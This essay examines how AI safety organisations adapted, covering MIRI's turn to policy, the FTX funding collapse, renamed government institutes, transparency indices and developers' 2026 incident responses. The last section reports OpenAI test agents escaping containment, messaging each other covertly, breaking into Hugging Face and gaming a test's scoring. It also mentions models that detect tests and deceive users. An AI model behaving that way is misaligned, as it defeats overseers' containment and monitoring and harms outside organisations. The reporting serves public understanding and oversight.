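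Secrecy limited what anyone could learn from the failure. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Outside scientists might have been able to tell, and might have spotted a flaw earlier, but they had not seen the work. The result counts against Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the research significantly, unless progress would have been even slower without it. It does not show that secrecy caused the failure, because ambitious research often fails in public too.

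### From research to a campaign

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan and arguing with other researchers about how bad the situation was. In 2023 it began speaking to the general public, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon had become chief executive a few months earlier, and Soares had become president. MIRI described its new objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

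Two changes in MIRI's outlook led to this. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuading people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) noted that an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt had been the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and had led to questions at a White House press briefing. Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader asked the guests to estimate the chance of a doomsday scenario.

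These events were good evidence that people would listen, but weaker evidence that governments would act. MIRI accepted this. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that everything else was even less likely to work. However, MIRI was comparing chances too small for anyone to measure, so a modest change in mood could reverse the ranking.

In 2018 Soares had argued against outreach because many others were already doing it and MIRI was better at research. The warmer public response answers only part of that argument, because it does not show that MIRI had become good at politics. A staff member made a similar point in a published dissent from the new strategy, and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and give regulators and laboratories better technical evidence. The staff member also doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years.

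Several readers of the announcement praised MIRI's humility in giving up work its staff had devoted their careers to. Another reader asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge could run a political campaign. One predicted that MIRI would gain little influence and would discourage others from technical research, though nobody has measured whether either happened.

### What the campaign has produced

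MIRI set up a team to study how an international halt could work, and it published a draft agreement. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI says members of Congress reported that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that it is too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis that MIRI started that year.

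MIRI's 2026 budget reflects the change in its work. It planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research and $2.6 million on running the organisation. The research figure includes most of the governance work, so little was left for the mathematics that was once MIRI's purpose.

Raising money for the new strategy was harder than MIRI had hoped. At the end of 2024, when it held about $16 million, MIRI warned that it did not know how many of its old funders would support communication and policy. A year later it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI (2025) reported just over $1.8 million in donations and all $1.6 million of the available matching money, for a total of $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. Together with the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left, this would pay for about 20 months at the planned rate of spending,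 a little short of the two years MIRI likes to keep in reserve. The fundraiser was the first large test of whether donors would pay for the new strategy, though the shortfall does not show that the strategy is bad, because donors can be wrong.

By November 2026 the public debate had moved towards MIRI's position. MIRI mentioned Jacob Coxon's resignation, calls by chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. These events help MIRI's campaign for a halt, but others caused most of them. To claim credit, MIRI would need evidence that its arguments changed what particular people did. In its 2025 fundraising post, two years into the campaign, it still hoped to hire someone to measure which messages worked.

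### What critics say about MIRI's beliefs

A more basic criticism is that MIRI's conclusion stays the same however often its plans change. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, wrote that Yudkowsky had once imagined hand-coded AI and doubted neural networks. The technology turned out to be completely different, but in her view the central story stayed the same. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence could refute the story. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, so they have a stake in the debate.

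Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied under MIRI's fundraising post that the type of AI had never mattered much to the argument. He said that any system powerful enough to end wars or cure ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, and that neural networks make the problem worse because people understand them less well. He added that current systems already deceive their users and develop unintended drives, as MIRI had expected.

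Another commenter answered that MIRI claims advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which requires a much more detailed account of how real systems work than the claim that such AI will be hard to make safe. This objection has force, because deceptive behaviour in today's models is evidence that training can go wrong, but people who expect serious accidents and people who expect extinction would both have predicted it. MIRI could make its view easier to test by naming results that would lower its estimate of the danger. It in effect applied such a test to its research programme, which it dropped for lack of progress.

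### How an organisation remembers its past

In its 2025 fundraising post, MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building advanced AI safely. This leaves out the original plan to speed up AI and the years of community building, although MIRI had described both in January 2024. That longer account also simplifies the founding. According to the *Timeline*, the organisation's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The mission therefore included at least the word "friendly" from the start, and building AI remained the official purpose for three years after MIRI says it changed its mind.

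People can misremember events without meaning to mislead. Sabien dated the failed research push to 2020 and 2021, but posts from the time place it between 2017 and 2020. One of MIRI's harshest critics in the same discussion later checked old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and admitted to misremembering important details.

Organisations also choose which changes to write about. A leader can turn a new theory or a failed experiment into a good post, but has less reason to publish an account of a personal quarrel or a donor's quiet refusal. Organisations' own histories will make change look more reasoned than it was. Posts written before the outcome was known are the best protection against this. Soares's 2018 post is valuable because it contains predictions that turned out badly.

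### When a funder disappears

Unlike MIRI, the groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund could not choose when to change. The fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Some grantees had already hired people in expectation of money that never arrived. Others had received their grants but did not know whether they could spend them, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover recent payments. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, said it would return its $1.25 million. FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has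 supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed many of the movement's main organisations, eventually paid back $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

FTX had also given Anthropic about $500 million, but in exchange for shares. The bankruptcy managers sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic kept the original money. A company that sells shares can therefore survive an investor's collapse more easily than a charity can survive a donor's.

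The collapse also made the remaining large funder more powerful. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future for about two months, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and then set a higher bar for its grants. A project could change its plans to meet that bar without having learned anything new about AI risk.

### What effective altruism organisations changed

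Two trustees of Effective Ventures, William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, had also worked with the Future Fund. They stepped back from decisions about FTX and later left the charities' boards. In December 2023 Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. This was sensible, because the crisis had shown that a legal claim against Effective Ventures could threaten all its projects at once, even those that had never taken FTX money.

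It is harder to say whether the movement became better at noticing warnings. *TIME* reported in March 2023 that several people had warned leaders of the movement years earlier about the conduct of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Both accounts can be true, since a person may hear that someone is dishonest in business without suspecting him of stealing from customers.

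One person suggested creating a way to pool such hints, because many people each knew a small part of what was happening. This remedy follows from Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The same person acknowledged that a system designed around the last scandal may miss the next one.

At first, lawyers advised many leaders to say little, so the movement's members heard little from them when they most wanted an explanation. Later, the organisations began to explain their governance more fully, and some AI safety groups played down their links with effective altruism. Playing down these links protects a group's reputation, but it can make it harder for outsiders to see who funds whom.

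### A new name for the largest funder

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining that it increasingly worked with donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It said it had directed more than $100 million from these other donors in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025. It reorganised its programmes into funds that several donors could support, but continued to work on the same main causes, including AI risk.

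The wish for more donors made sense after FTX's collapse and after a decision by the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024 it stopped funding several smaller areas, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend such grants but had to find other funders for them. More donors would give the staff more freedom, but two people will still have most of the influence over what the field's largest funder can do until other donors supply a much larger share of the money.

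### An institute with no room to adapt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It was among the first academic groups to study extinction risks from AI. Of its donors, Open Philanthropy alone gave it more than £13 million in 2018. But the institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. An organisation that cannot hire or raise money has little room to try a new strategy, even if it sees the need for one. James March's simulation suggests that a hiring freeze also does slower harm, because a group that never replaces its staff gradually stops learning.

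Most of this story comes from the institute, and the faculty has given little public explanation. In the institute's final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg blamed slow and rigid university administration, but admitted that the institute had not worked hard enough on its relations with the faculty. An old racist email by Bostrom caused a scandal in January 2023 and may have affected the final decision, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

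The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of the Future of Humanity Institute, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit and has grown since. It gave up the university's prestige but could then hire whom it liked.

### Public institutes and the word "safety"

The British and American institutes faced a different danger, a change in their governments' priorities. Leaders at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 talked mainly about investment and growth, and US Vice President JD Vance told them he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three days later Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

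Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but he also said it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team to study how criminals use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government was ignoring real harms to people. Research on the most severe risks continued, and the £15 million fund for AI alignment research that the institute launched in July 2025 is hard to describe as a retreat from safety.

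In the United States, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and the director of the US AI Safety Institute left soon afterwards. In March *Wired* reported that the government had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

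CAISI's mandate includes helping American companies, opposing burdensome foreign rules and looking for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems. It still tests whether American models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It has also published critical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Tests of foreign models can be good science, but CAISI's choice of models now serves trade policy as well as safety.

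The table compares the changes at five organisations.

| Organisation | Name | Mandate | Budget | Actual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2023–26 | Same | From technical research to policy and communication | Roughly stable, with a rise planned for 2026 | Almost completely different |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | New | The same causes for more donors | More money from outside donors | Mostly the same |
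| Future of Humanity Institute, 2020–24 | Same until it closed | Same until it closed | No new fundraising | Shrank, then ended |
| UK institute, 2025 | New | Adds crime, drops bias and free speech | No cut announced with the new name | Model testing and alignment research continue |
| US institute, 2025 | New | Adds competitiveness and foreign models | Small from the start, with up to $10 million in 2024 | Testing continues, with more attention to China |

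An organisation's name is a poor guide to what it does. MIRI still calls itself a research institute, although it mostly campaigns. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of its safety work. The American case is more mixed because the institute's mandate changed along with its name. Tests, staff and spending are better evidence of whether such a body has drifted from its mission.

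### Did safety advocates keep an old strategy?

The political change also raised questions about the campaigners who had helped create these institutes. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that they kept their 2023 strategy after it had stopped working. In 2023, politicians knew little about AI and wanted experts to explain it. Safety advocates could offer recommendations along with information, and they persuaded the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, among others.

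By the time Leicht wrote, after the Paris summit, politicians thought they understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights, such as the one over SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Leicht sees three ways to win in these conditions, and thinks the safety movement lacked all of them:

- Voters could demand action, but although most support AI safety rules when asked, few rank them among their main concerns.
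- A political party could adopt the cause. US Republicans associated it with Democrats, but Democrats did little to defend it.
- Both parties could quietly agree on a measure, but that usually works only if it is cheap, and many safety measures are costly.

Leicht warns advocates against two tempting responses. One is to rename safety "security" and present the same proposals, but politicians would see through this. The other is to accept easy victories, such as state laws, that would strengthen the movement's partisan image and achieve little.

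One reader supported the argument with the history of nuclear testing. Scientists who wanted a test ban in the 1950s relied on their expertise, but opponents found equally qualified scientists who disagreed, and the public came to trust both groups less. Another reader thought the language of security could be more than a new label. This reader took safety to mean preventing the harm a country might do to others and security to mean preventing the harm others might do to it, and thought only security would persuade governments to cooperate.

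Events since then have partly contradicted Leicht. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and its rules on safety frameworks achieved more than he expected of a state law. The British institute continued its research under the new label, though it did not have to win votes in a hostile legislature. Leicht also doubted that a warning accident would come in time to change politics, but the incidents of 2026 changed politics without a catastrophe.

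Leicht's fear of partisan attacks looks better founded. In *AI #189*, published in October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described a campaign of personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, and above all on effective altruism. Mowshowitz supports the safety side, so his account of its opponents' motives is not neutral, but Leicht had predicted such attacks.

MIRI had dropped the 2023 strategy earlier than most and appealed directly to the public. Its book was endorsed by both the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the Trump adviser Steve Bannon, which suggests that the issue need not be partisan. But a worldwide halt is the most expensive policy proposed, and Leicht's argument implies that support for it will weaken once politicians have to say who would bear the cost.

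### Patrons instead of rivals

Non-profits and public institutes compete for staff and grants, but they cannot lose customers to a rival that releases a product first, so they have more freedom to admit mistakes. A frontier developer that described its main research as a failure would alarm its investors, whereas MIRI did so without losing sales. MIRI also fits threat-rigidity theory poorly, because it gave up familiar work as its leaders became more frightened.

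This freedom comes with dependence on a few people. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of the support MIRI listed in 2020. Ministers can quickly change the British institute's task because no law fixes it, and the institute also needs developers to give it access to their models. An adviser in that position may soften an unwelcome finding without being asked. Companies depend on investors too, but a large company has many of them and also earns money from customers.

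A non-profit can also continue with a poor strategy for as long as its donors believe in it, because it has no falling sales to reveal the problem. Donors could supply some of the missing discipline by asking grantees, before giving them money, what results would count as failure, and publishing the answers. They would also need to tolerate honest reports of failure, or grantees would learn to promise less.

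Reserves also affected how much time organisations had to adjust. MIRI had enough money to spend two years looking for a new plan without holding a fundraiser, while some Future Fund grantees had to find new money within weeks.

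## How open the organisations are: release decisions and transparency scores

MIRI kept most of its research private from 2018, so when the research failed, outsiders could not help explain why. Deciding how much to share is harder for AI developers, because much of what they know would help rivals or attackers as well as critics. Since 2019, several have changed their minds about how much to share, some more than once.

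A developer can be open in several ways:

- It can publish its research, so that other scientists can use its ideas and find mistakes in them.
- It can release a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. It cannot take the weights back afterwards.
- It can disclose how it built and tested a model, including the training data, the computing power and the results of safety tests.
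- It can let outside evaluators test a model, often before release and under a confidentiality agreement.

A company can become more open in one of these ways and less open in another. In 2025, for example, Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models but no technical report explaining how it made them.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but did not release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. The company published a paper and a model about 8 per cent of the full size, then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

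OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes a staged release that began in February. But according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted that approach in May, when it revised its decision to withhold the model. OpenAI had, however, promised in its original announcement to discuss the policy again within six months.

Critics thought OpenAI had raised an alarm without enough evidence, and EFF, a digital rights group, warned that unsupported hints of danger carry risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research is sustainable only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release.

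OpenAI used the delay to gather evidence. Its research partners studied the full model and found that people could consider its text as credible as *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also found little sign of misuse, and gave this as one reason for releasing the larger versions. That could mean the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, or that withholding the full model had limited misuse. By August the delay was achieving less because, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

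OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 may have changed other researchers' habits more than it prevented harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the largest versions of a similar model. Releasing the model in stages was a careful way to make an irreversible decision, since OpenAI could stop after any step. But a staged release works only if the company can keep the remaining weights secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried one in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

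### Competition becomes a stated reason

OpenAI cited only the risk of misuse when it held back the full GPT-2 model. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and methods because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI was more open about the dangers of GPT-4. It let more than 50 outside experts test the model before release and published a long account of the risks.

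Competition later pushed OpenAI towards openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Within two weeks Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. In August the company released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests. Its staff deliberately trained the larger model to be dangerous in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it still fell short of the "High" risk level. OpenAI kept the training data private.

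Google DeepMind became more cautious about publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers convince more colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff said the company was especially reluctant to publish work that could help rivals or make its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Google continued to release the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

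For years, Meta was the best-known American supporter of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. That week he also told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers for open models.

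Meta could present releasing Muse Glimmer's weights but not Muse Spark's as a sensible policy of judging each model separately. For this to count as learning, Meta would have to say what it found in Muse Spark that made releasing its weights unwise and did not apply to Muse Glimmer.

### A hundred questions about disclosure

Individual decisions like these do not show whether the industry as a whole is becoming more open. The most ambitious attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses) and give one point for each "yes".

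In the latest edition, 34 of the questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. The index measures disclosure and, in a few questions, access, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor safeguard.

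Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the scoring works:

1. The team contacts developers and asks each to write a report answering all 100 questions. In 2025 it contacted 23, and seven agreed.
2. For important companies that do not take part, the researchers search public documents themselves. They did this for six companies in 2025.
3. Two team members score each answer separately and settle their differences. In 2025 they agreed at first on 89 per cent of 1,300 decisions.
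4. Each company sees its scores and can correct them or publish more. This stage raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average.

A score therefore depends partly on effort. The team also used an AI system to search for information on the six companies that did not write reports. It found relevant material that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on an average of eight.

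| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Range | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | The researchers' own searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Reports from all 14 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Reports from seven, searches for six |

Transparency scores rose in 2024 largely because developers were asked to answer the questions directly, and did. The questions had not changed, but each developer made new information public on about 17 of them on average. This was a gain in openness, though companies that answer once may not do so again. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the developers the team contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

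### Why the average fell after 2024

About 11 points of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, and the other 6 came from lower scores at the same companies. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their published scores averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

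Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Some questions became harder. A company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, since a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each type of data. Nobody has scored the 2024 answers against the 2025 questions, so the net effect is unknown. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria, but its title is more definite than the averages justify.

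Scores also depend on who supplies the answers. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average fell only from 56 to 54, although five of the seven scored lower. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged more than twice the score of those that didn't. One reason is that staff can supply facts no outsider could find. But the companies that didn't write their own reports also did worse on six questions that outsiders could easily check, so they seem to be less open in general.

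Some of the decline is certainly real, because Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power and wrote much less about how it enforced its usage rules. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped reporting the energy it used for training. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, even though it still released the weights of its main model. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, partly because its main model no longer had open weights. Harder questions can't fully explain the decline, since IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and that of Writer, a business software company, rose from 56 to 72.

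The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they were still somewhat above their starting point. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), by contrast, cites the 17-point fall as evidence that companies have not improved over time. Among the six, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

All these scores are also becoming outdated. The 2025 edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

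### What safety-minded developers keep to themselves

Among the three frontier developers that say they have a safety mission, Anthropic scored 46 in 2025, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points for computing power or for the properties of their training data. Both earned 60 per cent of the available points on risks and 80 per cent on safeguards built into the model, while Google earned 20 and 40 per cent. These topic scores are more useful than the total for judging a safety organisation, because the total gives the languages in a training set the same weight as an outside test for dangerous abilities.

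Developers that release their models' weights can still disclose little else about them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known developers of open models, averaged about 30 points, less than Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Missing information is a safety concern because people who adapt an open model take on risks they may know little about. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that what a model's documentation covers depends mainly on its developer, not on how widely people use the model.

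Companies face different pressures, so the wide range of scores is weaker evidence that they choose how open to be than Wan and colleagues claim. Their argument assumes that pressures across the industry would affect every company. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. IBM's model is also small, with an estimated total cost of $10 million, so IBM gives away less of value by describing how it made the model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI compete more directly with one another, and all scored between 31 and 46.

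### Two reasons for the same silence

Anthropic told the researchers that 27 of the items were proprietary and that it withheld them to protect its competitive position. Google's reasons were more varied. It refused to say how much computing power it had used because the figure could help competitors and, combined with other facts, could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its model.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company withheld information for safety or for competitive reasons, because withholding it usually keeps it from both attackers and rivals. The reason is easier to infer when the information would help only one of these groups. No company in the 2025 index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to promote its model. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorisation instead of ability. The size of the overlap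 would hardly help anyone plan an attack, so safety is a poor explanation for leaving it out. A company might leave it out to avoid embarrassment, or because it never measured the overlap.

A company's safety reason for restricting access to a model is more believable when the restriction costs it money. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose security flaws to attackers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic lost some sales for a time, though an exclusive launch also attracts attention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI likewise limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users in November.

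### When saying less is good adaptation

Withholding a model is easiest to justify when the company can name a specific danger that a delay would reduce. If a model can find software flaws, defenders can use the extra weeks to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The benefit is limited if other developers soon release something similar. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimates that open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones after about four months. Four months could be very valuable for repairing software, but it does little about a danger that has no quick remedy.

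Companies rarely need to stay completely silent for security reasons, because they can name the type of protection they use without publishing the details. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail gives attackers little or no help.

An organisation can also disclose information to a regulator without publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on such private disclosure. This keeps dangerous details from attackers and trade secrets from rivals. But independent researchers cannot correct mistakes in information they cannot see, and voters cannot tell whether the regulator acted on it.

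More disclosure might also speed up competition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the models they use internally, including for AI research. It concedes that this could intensify the race but expects the effect to be small compared with the benefit of better oversight. The effect depends heavily on what companies disclose, because a report on how a company supervises its internal models helps rivals less than one on how much those models speed up its research.

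### When secrecy removes useful criticism

An organisation that wants to correct its mistakes needs people who can find them and are free to point them out. In March's simulation, an organisation stopped learning once everyone in it agreed, and outside critics are one source of disagreement. Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons would remove this kind of information. Rivals might still make the comparison, but they have less access to Gemini and have their own reasons to criticise it.

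Critics benefit from published test results only if they can check them. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index reported tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results on time, and only IBM made a risk test repeatable. The questions in a test for biological weapons knowledge may themselves be dangerous to release, but this reason for caution does not apply to tests of honesty or discrimination.

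Outside evaluators can examine what a company will not publish, but the company usually chooses them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that evaluators with early access to a model may appear to risk losing that access if they publish unflattering results. In 2025 only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, so readers often could not check how independent those parties were. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, which should give the evaluators a fuller view but will not by itself make them independent.

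Openness cannot solve every problem evaluators face. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well when a company is hiding a system that people could otherwise understand. Recent models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to their weights and training records may not show how they act outside tests. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis based on his own ratings of six cases. If he is right, evaluators will also need to watch models in ordinary use, which companies will find harder to allow because it exposes customers' data and unreleased work.

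*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model. Evaluators would then have less reason to soften their findings, and the developer could still keep the weights and dangerous details private. Developers may resist because they would have to show unreleased models to people they did not choose.

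## How companies responded to the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers found that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers, and they had to explain in public how they supervise models before release. Their responses are a fairly direct test of whether they learn from accidents, since a company that does should be able to name the cause, remove it and handle the next incident better.

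### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The break-in at Hugging Face, which started on 11 July, grew out of a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) took part.

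OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two warnings before the incident. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. But the leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, which fits Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy.

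OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on the training runs and internal tools it considered most dangerous. Constantin reports that the software was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore based its protections on a guess about the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

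OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the break-in.

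METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, but agrees that most agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they misjudged the scoring. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped those agents.

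### The August pause and the unfinished rewrite

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research on any task that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restarted the work piece by piece. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

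Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that the work would stay halted for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

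In the same August statement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. By the start of December no rewritten version had appeared, and the edition announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still in force. That edition already required safeguards during development for any model rated Critical. OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, before the break-in, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law.

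OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. On 29 September it issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, which cover how to train, contain and monitor models. They include safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A month later it revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, though CNA reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

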